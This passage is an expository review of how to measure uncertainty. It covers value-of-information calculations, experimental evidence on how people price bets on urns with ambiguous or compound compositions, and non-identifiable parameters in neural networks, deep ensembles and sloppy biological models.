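EVPPI(ψ) = E[ max_d E[ NB(d) | ψ ] ] − max_d E[ NB(d) ]

The first term is the expected net benefit of a service that learns ψ, and nothing else, before choosing. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes the result as the maximum expected benefit from further research on that parameter. Learning every parameter gives the expected value of perfect information. The expected value of sample information is the corresponding quantity for a study of a particular size, which leaves some doubt. *Value of Information* applies the method to point estimates as well as treatment choices, by treating the estimate as the decision.

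*The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* applies the method to U@Uni, a programme that encourages new university students to adopt healthier habits. For the decision to develop and implement the programme in full, perfect information was worth £39 per person. With 464,891 people starting university in the UK in 2012, that came to £18.3 million in the first year, the most society should pay for research to settle the matter. The parameters that contributed most to the uncertainty about the decision were the programme's effect on physical activity and the probability that non-smokers would start smoking without the programme.

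For the decision to roll the programme out, perfect information was worth only £1.71 per person, probably because development costs no longer counted at that stage, which would make one option more clearly better. A measure calculated from the posterior alone could not reflect this difference, because it does not include the costs of the options.

### When nobody knows the decision

People often report uncertainty before anyone knows how it will be used. For example, a laboratory publishes an estimate, or a company releases a classifier, and others decide later what to do with it. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) intended his entropy-based measure for experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

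DeGroot replies that a measure without a stated loss still implies one. For example, choosing entropy amounts to choosing the task of reporting a distribution under logarithmic loss. Dawid and Sebastiani (1999), in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design*, similarly start from criteria that depend only on variances and covariances and work back to the decisions behind them. DeGroot's reply is mathematically correct and shows that leaving the loss unstated is not a neutral choice, but it does not show that scientists are trying to do well at the implied task.

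The loss can also be hard to state even when the decision is known. A doctor may struggle to say how many needless operations are as bad as one missed tumour. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention two remedies from the statistician Christian Robert, an intrinsic loss and a random loss.

An intrinsic loss compares the predictions of the reported parameter value with those of the true value, so we don't have to specify separately how bad each error is. For the machine, we can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the reported bias's prediction from the true bias's prediction. The best report is then the posterior mean, and its expected loss is the mutual information. This loss therefore gives an output-space measure even though the question is about the parameter.

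A random loss treats the loss itself as uncertain and averages over the possibilities. Suppose someone will offer a ticket that pays 1 on green, but nobody knows its price r yet. Write v(r) for the value of learning the bias before deciding whether to buy, and m for the mean of the posterior:

v(r) = E[ max(θ − r, 0) ] − max(m − r, 0)

The variance and the mutual information are both weighted sums of these values over all prices:

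Var(θ) = ∫ 2 v(r) dr

I(Y;θ) = ∫ v(r) / [ r(1−r) ] dr, in nats

The weights are the curvatures of the convex functions behind squared error and logarithmic loss. For Ruth, the expected value of learning the bias, v(r), is r²/2 for prices up to one half and (1−r)²/2 above that. Integrating v(r) with each weight again gives a variance of 1/12 and mutual information of 0.193 nats. If every price is equally likely, the expected value of learning the bias is half the variance. Mutual information gives more weight to prices near 0 and 1, so it suits someone who expects to bet on rare events.

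This is a good reason to report variance or mutual information when the decision is unknown but will depend on the next outcome. The average can still mislead someone who faces one particular price. Averaged over all prices, learning the bias is worth 0.0067 to Lena and 0.00125 to Karim, but at a price of 0.5 only Karim gains from it. The average is also a poor guide to decisions that depend on the bias itself, such as estimating it to within 0.05.

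### When the model is wrong

All of these calculations use a person's own beliefs, so they cannot show that those beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone is certain that the bias is 0.3 when it is really 0.7. The spread and the disagreement are both zero, and the person calculates that learning the bias is worth nothing. The person guesses red, expecting to lose 0.3 per press on average, but actually loses 0.7. Even the entropy of the prediction is correct, because biases of 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.88 bits.

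*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes disasters of this kind. Engineers who analyzed the seals on the space shuttle Challenger gave too little attention to how temperatures below the calibrated range would affect them. Financial models before 2008 left out the possibility that mortgages in distant regions would fail together, rather than including it with a wide interval around its probability. A value-of-information calculation has the same limit, since it can estimate the value of resolving only the unknowns that the model contains.

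Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this objection. They say that a model's uncertainty alone is not enough to decide whether to trust it, and that we need to test its predictions against something outside the model. Their framework uses the same loss for this test. The average loss on real outcomes equals the loss of someone who knows the true probabilities plus the extra loss from acting on the model's beliefs instead. For the person who guesses red, this is 0.7 = 0.3 + 0.4.

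Alamri and colleagues use a similar check alongside the measures of uncertainty. Their grounding term is the divergence between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities. In this example it is 0.34 nats, while the disagreement between the predictions is zero. Calculating it requires the true probabilities, which are rarely available outside simulations.

In one simulation, a neural network trained on few examples was too confident. With more data, its predictions became more uncertain and closer to the truth. A logistic regression could draw only a straight boundary between two classes when the true boundary was curved, so it stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data it received. Someone who looked only at its predictions could easily have mistaken the excess uncertainty for randomness in the data.

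## Urns with a uniform or an all-or-nothing composition: how people price the bets

Someone who maximises expected utility prices a bet on the next light using only the averaged prediction, so Ruth and Omar should pay the same for it. Experimental economists have tested whether people behave this way, using urns of coloured balls instead of the machine.

Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known urn choice in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You name a colour, draw a ball from the urn you choose, and win if it has that colour. Most people prefer the known urn, whichever colour they name. No single belief about the unknown urn explains this, because avoiding it for red suggests that fewer than half its balls are red, and avoiding it for black suggests that fewer than half are black. Economists call such unknown chances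 ambiguity, and they call the preference for the known urn ambiguity aversion. In *Size Doesn't Really Matter*, Pulford and Colman (2009) found that 149 participants showed similar levels of aversion with urns of 2, 10 and 100 balls.

### Halevy's four urns

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, added two urns whose compositions are random but have known chances. Each of the four urns held ten balls:

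- **Known:** five red and five black.
- **Unknown:** any number of red balls from 0 to 10.
- **Uniform:** a ticket from a bag of eleven, numbered 0 to 10, sets the number of red balls.
- **All-or-nothing:** the bag has only two tickets, 0 and 10, so all the balls have the same colour.

Before anyone draws a ticket, the all-or-nothing urn gives people exactly Omar's belief, and the uniform urn gives them a version of Ruth's with eleven possible biases. The entropy of the composition is higher for the uniform urn (3.46 bits) than for the all-or-nothing urn (1 bit), but the mutual information between the composition and one draw is lower for the uniform urn (0.36 bits) than for the all-or-nothing urn (1 bit).

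At the University of British Columbia, 104 people bet on a colour in each urn, with a prize of 2 Canadian dollars per urn. Halevy repeated the experiment with 38 students and prizes of $20. He priced the bets with a method that DeGroot published with Gordon Becker and Jacob Marschak in 1964. Each person states the smallest sure amount they would accept instead of the bet. If a random offer exceeds that amount, they receive the offer, and otherwise they play the bet. They can therefore miss a good offer if they overstate the amount, or have to accept a bad one if they understate it.

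| Urn | Mean price, $2 prize | Mean price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| Uniform | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.95 | 7.74 |

People clearly valued the known urn most. In the $2 round, Halevy found no statistically significant difference among the prices of the other three urns, and in the $20 round two tests gave conflicting results on whether they differed.

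These averages combine people who priced the urns very differently. Halevy published every subject's prices in the *Supplement to "Ellsberg Revisited"*. Across both rounds, 59 of the 142 people priced the all-or-nothing urn above the uniform one, 47 priced it below, and 36 gave both the same price.

### What the theories predict

A bet on the uniform or the all-or-nothing urn is a compound lottery, because one random draw sets the chances for the next. Reducing it means multiplying the probabilities and treating the result as a single lottery. Both urns then give an average chance of one half. Under expected utility with reduction, bets on the three known-chance urns therefore have the same price.

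Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth model of ambiguity in 2005. In this model, a person works out the expected utility of the bet for each possible composition, applies an increasing function g to each one, and averages the results. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the expected utility is the chance θ of winning, so the bet's value is E[g(θ)]. A concave g makes the person dislike spread in θ.

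Take g(x) = √x. The known urn is worth √0.5, or 0.707, which corresponds to a sure utility of 0.5. The uniform urn is worth

(1/11) (√0 + √0.1 + √0.2 + … + √1) = 0.646

and squaring this gives a sure utility of 0.42. The all-or-nothing urn is worth half of √0 plus half of √1, which is 0.5, or a sure utility of 0.25. Every strictly concave g gives the same order, because each urn's distribution over θ is a mean-preserving spread of the one before.

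Some choices of g turn the penalty for spread into a measure of epistemic uncertainty. With g(x) = 2x − x², the penalty is

g(1/2) − E[ g(θ) ] = Var(θ)

With g(x) = x − x ln x, the penalty is half the mutual information in nats when the posterior is symmetric around one half. This is because g(x) + g(1−x) equals 1 plus the entropy of a single draw, and symmetry makes the two terms equal on average. For a person with this g, the penalty on such bets is therefore proportional to the disagreement between the possible urns.

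The original smooth model concerns subjective beliefs and doesn't cover how people treat tickets drawn from a bag. Halevy remarks that someone who handles all objective chances alike would still reduce the lottery. Halevy and Feltkamp suggested in 2005 why people might not. In daily life, the same unknown circumstances often affect several outcomes. Suppose someone draws twice from the same urn, putting the first ball back, and wins a prize for each red ball. The chance of winning both times is 0.25 for the known urn, 0.35 for the uniform urn and 0.5 for the all-or-nothing urn, and the chance of losing both times is the same. The average payoff is equal for all three urns, but the risk grows from the first to the last. People may apply a rule that suits such bundles of bets even when they will draw only one ball.

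Uzi Segal's 1987 recursive model gives a different ranking. In it, a person values a chance p of winning at f(p), where f is typically convex, so an even chance is worth less than half the prize. They replace each possible composition with the sure amount it is worth to them, then use f again to value the lottery over those amounts. If there are more than two amounts, they start with the lowest and add each step up to the next amount, multiplied by f of the chance of getting at least that next amount.

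Let f(p) = p² and let utility be proportional to money. The known urn is worth f(0.5), or 0.25 of the prize. The all-or-nothing urn offers an even chance of a certain win, so it is also worth 0.25. All its risk resolves when someone draws the ticket, just as all the known urn's risk resolves when someone draws the ball. For the uniform urn, f affects both stages:

Σ [ f(r/10) − f((r−1)/10) ] f((11−r)/11) = 0.17

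with the sum running over r from 1 to 10. The uniform urn is therefore worth less than both of the others.

### How the subjects divided

Halevy sorted the subjects by their prices for the three known-chance urns. The totals for the two rounds are:

| Pattern | Theory it fits | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal, unknown urn equal too | Expected utility | 25 (18%) |
| All three equal, unknown urn lower | Maxmin | 1 |
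| Price falls or rises steadily from known to uniform to all-or-nothing | Smooth model | 58 (41%) |
| Known and all-or-nothing equal, uniform different | Segal's model | 58 (41%) |

In the maxmin theory, a person values an ambiguous bet by the worst admissible probabilities and, in the theory's standard form, reduces compound lotteries. The groups are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Halevy allowed for noise to place 47 people whose prices fitted none of the patterns exactly. When Halevy also required the price of the unknown urn to fit, each of the two large groups shrank to about 35% of subjects.

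The price of the unknown urn provided a test because it had not been used to form the two large groups. In the smooth group, people who priced the all-or-nothing urn further below the uniform one should discount the unknown urn more, while in Segal's group they should discount it less. The correlations had the predicted signs. They were 0.45 in the $2 round and 0.59 in the $20 round for the smooth group, and −0.62 and −0.77 for Segal's group.

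Reduction was also associated with indifference to ambiguity. Of the 23 people who priced the three known-chance urns alike, 22 gave the unknown urn the same price as the known one, compared with only 6 of the other 119. Part of this link comes from 17 people who priced every urn at exactly half the prize. They may have calculated the expected value or just picked a round number, but the link remained after Halevy excluded them.

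### More compositions, or compositions further apart

The uniform urn has more possible compositions than the all-or-nothing urn, and they lie closer together on average. Chew, Miao and Zhong (2017), in *Partial Ambiguity*, varied both the number and the spacing using decks of 100 red and black cards. The possible numbers of red cards formed an interval around 50, two separate intervals at the ends, or two points. For each deck with an unknown composition, they added one whose composition was chosen by an equal-chance draw.

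Two of the decks match what the mechanic told Ruth. The "middle half" deck has 25 to 75 red cards, and the "outer quarters" deck has 0 to 25 or 75 to 100. The 188 subjects chose between each bet and a list of rising sure payments. The values in the table, from the *Supplement to "Partial Ambiguity"*, measure how far down the list the subjects kept choosing the bet. Each variance is calculated as if all of the deck's possible compositions were equally likely.

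| Possible numbers of red cards | Compositions | Variance of θ | Mean value, unknown | Mean value, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 7.89 | – |
| 25 to 75 | 51 | 0.022 | 6.35 | 6.69 |
| 25 or 75 | 2 | 0.063 | 6.11 | 6.35 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 0.085 | 5.69 | 5.83 |
| 0 to 25 or 75 to 100 | 52 | 0.146 | 5.84 | 6.13 |
| 0 or 100 | 2 | 0.25 | 7.12 | 6.95 |

People disliked having more possible compositions. In the interval family, this effect cannot be separated from that of spread, because a wider interval has both more compositions and a higher variance. The family with two separate intervals helps to separate them. Starting from "0 or 100" and adding compositions towards the middle lowers both the variance and the mutual information, yet the mean value people gave the decks fell. Individuals differed, however. As the number of compositions rose in this family, 50 people valued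 the decks less and 33 valued them more, compared with 79 and 12 in the interval family.

People also valued a deck less as its two possible compositions moved further apart, but only up to a point. The mean value fell from 7.89 for the even deck to 6.11 for "25 or 75", then rose to 7.12 for the unknown all-or-nothing deck. Of the 188 subjects, 80 valued this deck the same as the even one, 74 valued it less and 34 valued it more. In a follow-up experiment, 106 students valued the unknown deck with "0 or 100" red cards significantly more than the one with "10 or 90". Another follow-up, with randomly drawn compositions, did not reproduce the rise at the extreme, so the finding is better supported for unknown decks.

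Neither type of measure predicts all of these values. Variance and mutual information rank the all-or-nothing deck as the most uncertain, but on average people preferred it to every deck except the even one. Counting compositions fails too, because people valued "25 to 75" above "25 or 75" even though it allows more compositions. Pulford and Colman's result is also hard to explain by counting, since the unknown urn has 3 possible compositions with two balls and 101 with a hundred.

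Segal's model fits the data better. With f(p) = p², it values the even deck and the all-or-nothing deck at 0.25, the full range at 0.17 and the other three decks at about 0.19. The subjects' mean values follow this order, except that the top two differ. The smooth model instead puts the outer quarters below the full range. *What is partial ambiguity?* (2021) makes the general point that someone who dislikes ambiguity may prefer full to partial ambiguity. On average, though, the subjects slightly preferred the outer quarters to the full range.

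Segal's model still does not describe everyone. Chew and colleagues classified 127 subjects by how they valued the randomly drawn decks. Of these, 53 fitted recursive expected utility, the form that the smooth model takes, and 54 fitted a model of Segal's kind. Halevy found almost the same even split. Chew and colleagues could assign 89 subjects to one of these types for both the unknown and the random decks, and 30 of them changed type between the two.

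### Engineers and other students

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, repeated Halevy's comparison with 115 students in Paris, using two-ball urns and a €50 prize. They found a weaker link than Halevy did between reducing compound risks, which means pricing them like the simple risk, and being indifferent to ambiguity. Of the 17 students who reduced every compound risk, 4 were still averse to ambiguity, and all 4 came from an elite engineering school. Of the 30 students who were indifferent to ambiguity, 17 did not reduce compound risks. The engineering students reduced them no more often than the other students.

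A separate group of 94 students priced bets with known chances. At an even chance of winning, they valued the simple bet at €22.65 on average and the all-or-nothing bet at €22.17. The average fell to €20.72 for a bet on an urn that the experimenters would fill by drawing two balls from a larger urn. That urn could also end up with one ball of each colour, so its possible chances of winning were less spread out than those of the all-or-nothing bet, yet the students valued it less. As in Segal's model, they barely lowered their price for a risk that resolved in a single step.

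The broader link between the two attitudes has held up in other samples. Chew and colleagues list correlations of 0.44 to 0.85 between people's discounts for ambiguity and for compound risk, including 0.49 in a sample of 3,146. Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023), in *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn*, found that both attitudes were also related to how people value nearly objective even chances, such as whether the last digit of a recorded temperature is odd. They contrast Keynes's explanation of the dislike of unknown urns, that people prefer some sources of uncertainty to others, with Ellsberg's, that people weight the possible compositions pessimistically.

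### Why prices do not settle the measure

The experiments show that many people distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same averaged prediction. They also show that an all-or-nothing urn can feel much like a known even chance, although output-space measures place the two at opposite extremes. But a low price doesn't necessarily mean that a person is more uncertain.

In the experiment with 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also varied the chance of winning. The average discount for compound risk rose from €0.36 when the chance was 1/12 to €1.20 at 1/2 and €2.23 at 11/12, mainly among students who priced the compound bets first. Moving the prize to the other colour turns a chance of 1/12 into 11/12 without changing what anyone knows about the urn. The entropy, variance and mutual information all stay the same, so a discount that changes with the winning colour cannot measure uncertainty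 about the urn.

People may also avoid an unknown urn when its uncertainty can only help them. Jabarian (2022) studied a bet that pays if two balls drawn from the same urn match, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The chance of a match is θ² + (1−θ)², which is lowest, at one half, when the urn is evenly split. The unknown urn, whatever its composition, is therefore at least as good as the evenly split known urn, but people often chose the known one. No increasing g can explain this choice.

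Some of the discount may reflect the difficulty of the problem. Halevy notes that average prices fall as the urns seem less simple, from the known urn to the all-or-nothing, the uniform and the unknown, although many individuals departed from this order. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023), in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, treat ambiguity and complexity as separate influences on such choices. If failing to multiply probabilities is a mistake, a measure fitted to these prices would reproduce the mistake. Difficulty probably does not explain the whole discount, since Abdellaoui and colleagues report that in a later experiment by Halevy, 20–30% of subjects still cared about ambiguity after learning to reduce compound lotteries.

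The prices measure how much people value a bet on an urn. The value of information is different: it is how much they would pay to look inside before naming a colour. With a $2 prize, someone who cares only about the average payoff would price the bet at $1 for all three known-chance urns, but would pay up to $1 to look inside the all-or-nothing urn, about $0.55 for the uniform urn and nothing for the urn with a known composition.

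## Models in which many parameter settings behave alike

In the machine with two lights, two different biases always give different predictions. But many different settings of a neural network's weights, or of the rate constants in a model of a cell, can give the same predictions. The spread of the parameters can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the predictions agree.

### Rearranging a network without changing it

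Take a small neural network with one layer of M hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network then adds up the results, using an output weight v for each unit:

f(x) = Σ v_m tanh(w_m · x + b_m)

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, only reorders the terms of a sum, so the network still computes the same function. The M hidden units can be ordered in M! ways. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of w_m, b_m and v_m together also leaves the function unchanged. We can do this for each unit separately, which multiplies the count by 2^M. Unless some units are duplicates or contribute nothing, every setting therefore belongs to a group of M! × 2^M settings with identical predictions. For M = 10, that is 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion.

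Suppose the data have identified the function exactly, and the posterior gives these settings equal probability. The entropy of the weights is then 31.8 bits for ten hidden units and 625 bits for a hundred, but the mutual information between the weights and the outcome is zero for every input.

These bits are a poor sign of ignorance, because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary and no fact about the world makes one arrangement right. Once a posterior has separated into one clump per arrangement, its entropy is that of a single clump plus 31.8 bits, so these bits also cancel when we compare the entropies of two such posteriors over the same network. The arrangements' effect on the variance of the weights does not cancel in this way, because it depends on how far apart the arrangements lie.

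Many networks use the ReLU function instead of tanh. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights by c, divide its outgoing weight by c, and get the same function. The equivalent settings now form a continuous curve that extends to infinity. Under a prior that is flat over the weights, the posterior would spread along the whole curve, no matter how much data we had.

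### Weights that data cannot settle

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses the uncertainty that remains when a ReLU network with one hidden layer has unlimited data. The prior is Gaussian, with higher density at smaller weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the network's output unchanged. If the squares of the incoming weights sum to A and the square of the outgoing weight is B, this rescaling changes their total to c²A + B/c², which has a single minimum. The prior density is therefore highest at one point on each curve of equivalent settings. Rügamer concludes that if the network has exactly the number of hidden units the true function needs, M, the posterior shrinks to the M! orderings of the units in one best setting. The weights therefore still have variance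 when the variance of the predictions has fallen to zero.

Extra hidden units allow more parameter settings to produce the same function. Suppose the true function needs one hidden unit and the network has two. The two units can contribute shares c and 1−c of the function if their weights are the original unit's weights multiplied by √c and √(1−c). Their contributions then add up to the original function and their squared weights add up to the original total, so the likelihood and the prior density are the same for every split. Rügamer shows that with five inputs the share c has a Beta(3, 3) distribution, which peaks at one half and has a standard deviation of 0.19 however much data arrives.

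To test the theory, Rügamer simulated data from a network with five hidden units and fitted networks with 5 to 40 units to between 64 and 16,384 examples. With five units, the predictions converged to the truth while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. In the wider networks, the shares closely followed the predicted distributions. The variance within a single arrangement vanished, which is puzzling because the exact posterior should keep some width along each rescaling curve. A prior of fixed strength makes unbalanced settings less probable without excluding them, and more data do not strengthen it. The remaining width would add to the uncertainty about the weights but would not change the main conclusion.

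The simulations also showed that an algorithm drawing samples from the posterior moves between arrangements less than once per run on average. This does not harm the predictions, because they are the same for every arrangement.

Rügamer counts the variance of the weights as epistemic uncertainty and argues that it matters for procedures that work directly on the weights. In continual learning, for example, a network learns one task after another, and some methods estimate which weights matter for the earlier tasks and protect them from change. Variance from equivalent weight settings distorted those estimates and made the updates too restrictive, and correcting for it helped the network adapt. But the correction removes this variance from the estimate, which suggests that the variance is a nuisance rather than something left to learn.

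### A button nobody has pressed

Young calls Rügamer's case the dual of another, in which training data fail to reduce uncertainty about the prediction itself. We can describe Young's counterexample with a two-button machine. The left button shows green or red with equal probability at each press. The right button always shows the same colour, which is equally likely to be green or red. Someone presses only the left button.

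Pressing the left button, however many times, gives no information about the right button. The mutual information between the right button's hidden colour and its next light stays at one bit, and none of that uncertainty is aleatoric. A single press of the right button would remove all of it. Young uses this example to prove that epistemic uncertainty cannot always be both the mutual information and the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would reduce and the part that only data from a different source would reduce.

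An observation can even raise mutual information on average. Suppose a hidden switch and the next light are two independent fair coin flips, and a sensor reports whether they match. The report raises the mutual information between the switch and the light from zero to one bit, because knowing the switch's position would now let us predict the light exactly, when before it would not have helped at all. The total uncertainty about the light stays at one bit, but the report changes it from aleatoric to epistemic. An observation can raise mutual information on average only if it is linked to the outcome by some route other than the parameter, so independent presses of an ordinary machine cannot have this effect.

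### What separately trained networks disagree about

Researchers usually can't compute the posterior of a large network. Many instead train a deep ensemble, which is the same network trained several times from different random starting weights, and measure how much the resulting networks disagree. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why these ensembles had outperformed approximate Bayesian methods. They suspected that the Bayesian methods explored only the area around one solution, while separate training runs found different functions.

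The distance between two networks' weights does not show whether the networks behave differently. The weights from two separate runs were nearly at right angles, but the weights of two shuffled copies of one network might be too. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions. In one test, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then gave them pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. For each method, they drew five networks and summed the divergences of each network's predictions from the five networks' average prediction. By their formula, this sum is five times the mutual information for a posterior that gives the five networks equal weight.

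| Source of the five networks | Summed divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate runs from random starts | 0.384 |
| Random steps away from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian around one solution, five main directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian around one solution, each weight varied independently | 0.034 |

Samples around one solution could lie far from it in weight space and still make similar predictions. Fort and colleagues also traced paths between separate solutions along which the predictions changed but the accuracy hardly did. Settings can therefore fit equally well and still make different predictions, unlike rearranged networks, whose predictions are identical.

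Later work tried to connect ensembles with Bayesian inference. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still explains their success as Fort and colleagues did. It credits Wilson and Izmailov (2020) with interpreting an ensemble as an approximate average over several peaks of the posterior, and Wild and others (2023) with a more rigorous link. Pearce and others (2020) showed that an ensemble approximates posterior inference if training pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior. Rügamer adds that an ordinary ensemble has the same form as the posterior when the network has exactly the units it needs and unlimited data. But all the networks then make the same predictions, so the match does not show that ensembles measure disagreement correctly.

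The experiments of Fort and colleagues show that separate training runs find different functions. They don't establish that those functions differ by as much as the evidence warrants, and Young gives reasons to doubt it. In a noisy version of the two-button machine, the right button shows its hidden colour nine times in ten, and the true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Ensembles of eight small networks gave 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 at the end. By then every network had learned the correct averaged prediction, an even chance, so they barely disagreed. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the disagreement depended instead on the starting weights, and doubling their scale would quadruple the variance of the predictions.

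### Two pipes and one meter

The parameters of many scientific models, unlike a network's weights, stand for physical quantities. Two parameter settings that make the same predictions about everything observed so far may therefore make different predictions if someone changes one of those quantities.

Suppose water enters a tank through two pipes, at a and b litres per minute. Nadia has an accurate meter on the total flow, so she knows that a + b lies between 9.9 and 10.1. She also knows from the width of the first pipe that a lies between 2.5 and 7.5. Pavel has a less accurate meter on each pipe, so he knows that a and b each lie between 4.5 and 5.5. Each considers every combination of a and b that fits what they know equally likely.

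Nadia's combinations form a long, thin strip with an area of 5 × 0.2 = 1. Pavel's form a square with an area of 1 × 1 = 1. Both posteriors have the same volume and a differential entropy of zero.

| Situation | Flow | Nadia's range | Pavel's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pipes open | a + b | 9.9 to 10.1 | 9 to 11 |
| Both flows doubled | 2a + 2b | 19.8 to 20.2 | 18 to 22 |
| First flow doubled | 2a + b | 12.4 to 17.6 | 13.5 to 16.5 |
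| Second pipe closed | a | 2.5 to 7.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 |

Nadia's plausible settings disagree less than Pavel's while the two pipes change together, and more when only one changes. In general, if valves multiply the flows by r and s, the total is

ra + sb = s(a + b) + (r − s)a

and Nadia's ignorance of a matters in proportion to the difference between r and s.

An output-space measure therefore needs a list of the situations to predict. If the list contains only today's arrangement of the valves, Nadia seems to know almost everything, but *a* could still be anywhere between 2.5 and 7.5, even after a thousand more readings of the total. She could work out both flows from one precise reading with the second pipe closed.

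### Sloppy models of the cell

Biologists face the same problem with dozens of parameters. They model a cell as a network of chemical reactions, with a rate constant for each reaction, and fit the constants to measurements of how concentrations change over time. They call a model "sloppy" if the fit responds strongly to a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all to the rest.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) tested 17 published models, with about ten to more than 200 parameters each. They calculated how much the predicted concentrations would change if the parameters changed slightly, using proportional changes because such results depend on how the parameters are scaled. The settings that change the predictions by a given small amount form an ellipsoid, whose axes are combinations of parameters.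 The length of each axis is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the sensitivity of the predictions along that axis. Short axes are called "stiff" and long ones "sloppy". In the pipes example, where only the total is measured, a + b is stiff and a − b is as sloppy as possible.

All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the sensitivities spanned a factor of more than a million, so the longest axis was more than a thousand times as long as the shortest. The sensitivities were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap separating the parameter combinations that mattered from the rest. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) reports the same pattern in models of insect flight, particle accelerators and the forces between atoms.

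Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked what this means for predictions, using a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Brown and others had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but it tightly constrained the predicted activity of the protein ERK after a dose of growth factor when another branch of the network was blocked.

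Measuring the parameters one at a time would be much less efficient. The ERK prediction depends on 24 of them, and Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that biologists would have to measure all 24 to within 25% to predict ERK about as well as the original fit did. If they left just one unmeasured, and its plausible values spanned a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be too uncertain to use. Every parameter would then have a narrower interval than after the original fit, but the predictions would disagree far more.

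This is a reversal if we judge parameter uncertainty by the individual intervals, but perhaps not if we judge it by volume. Like Nadia's strip, the region left by the original fit is long in some directions but very thin in others, and separate intervals do not show how thin it is.

### Pinning the parameters down

No experiment on a network's predictions can distinguish two arrangements of its hidden units. But a combination of sloppy parameters that hardly affects the results of one experiment may strongly affect those of another. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) used this in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design* to argue that the 48 parameters of the growth-factor model are knowable.

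Apgar and colleagues simulated 164,500 possible experiments, which varied the doses of two growth factors and raised or lowered the amounts of up to three proteins a hundredfold. The best single experiment determined 29 of the 48 parameter combinations to within 10%. Five experiments together determined all 48, and every individual parameter, to that accuracy. Each of the five had to be sensitive to combinations that the others missed. Twenty experiments chosen at random, or for being informative on their own, did not achieve this. Apgar and colleagues also warned that a model may predict badly if a prediction depends on information that the fitted experiments did not supply.

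Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna replied in *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* that part of the improvement came from having many more effective data points. Another weakness was that Apgar and colleagues had used the true parameter values to choose the experiments. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, instead started with wrong values, chose each experiment using the latest estimates, and fitted noisy simulated data. After six chosen experiments, the uncertainty of every parameter was below 10%, and predictions for untested conditions had also converged to the truth.

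In both studies, however, the researchers simulated the data with the same model they then fitted. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) asked what would happen if the real cell were more complicated than the model. To represent the real cell, they used a 70-parameter model that describes enzyme reactions in two steps where the original model uses one. They simulated the five experiments of Apgar and colleagues with the larger model and fitted the original model to the results.

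With 7,000 data points, a good model should have had a total squared error of about 7,000, measured in units of the noise, but the error was never below 96,000. The parameters still seemed well determined, with uncertainties below 40%, whereas some had earlier been uncertain by a factor of a million. But the model could no longer predict, because the new experiments made details matter that it left out.

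White and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on how intestinal cells survive radiotherapy. A model of DNA repair fitted the first 19 experiments adequately, with an estimated model error of 0.76 times the measurement noise. They then brought the total to 35 by adding experiments chosen to determine the model's parameters more precisely, and the estimated error rose to 2.0 times the noise.

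The same thing could happen to Nadia. If closing the second pipe raises the pressure in the first, her reading will not be the old value of a, and a model that adds two fixed flows will give her a precise but wrong answer. Apgar and colleagues were right that sloppiness does not make parameters unknowable. But their narrow intervals are only as trustworthy as the model, and the experiments that narrow the intervals most may be those in which the model fails. Such a failure also shows that a mechanism is missing from the model.

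### When the parameter is the answer

Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should focus more on predictions and less on parameters. This is good advice when the predictions of interest resemble the data, or when the fit constrains them anyway, as it did for ERK. But they also point out that experimental interventions and evolution act on individual parameters, which is a reason for caution. A mutation, for example, may change only one rate constant.

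In other work, the goal is to learn the parameter itself, as with the Hubble constant. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) argues for putting predictions first in machine learning, but acknowledges that statisticians commonly value parameters in their own right. Haußmann and colleagues also mention the mass of the top quark. If two candidate values for that mass predict the same results in the experiments done so far, a physicist who wants to know the mass is still uncertain about it.

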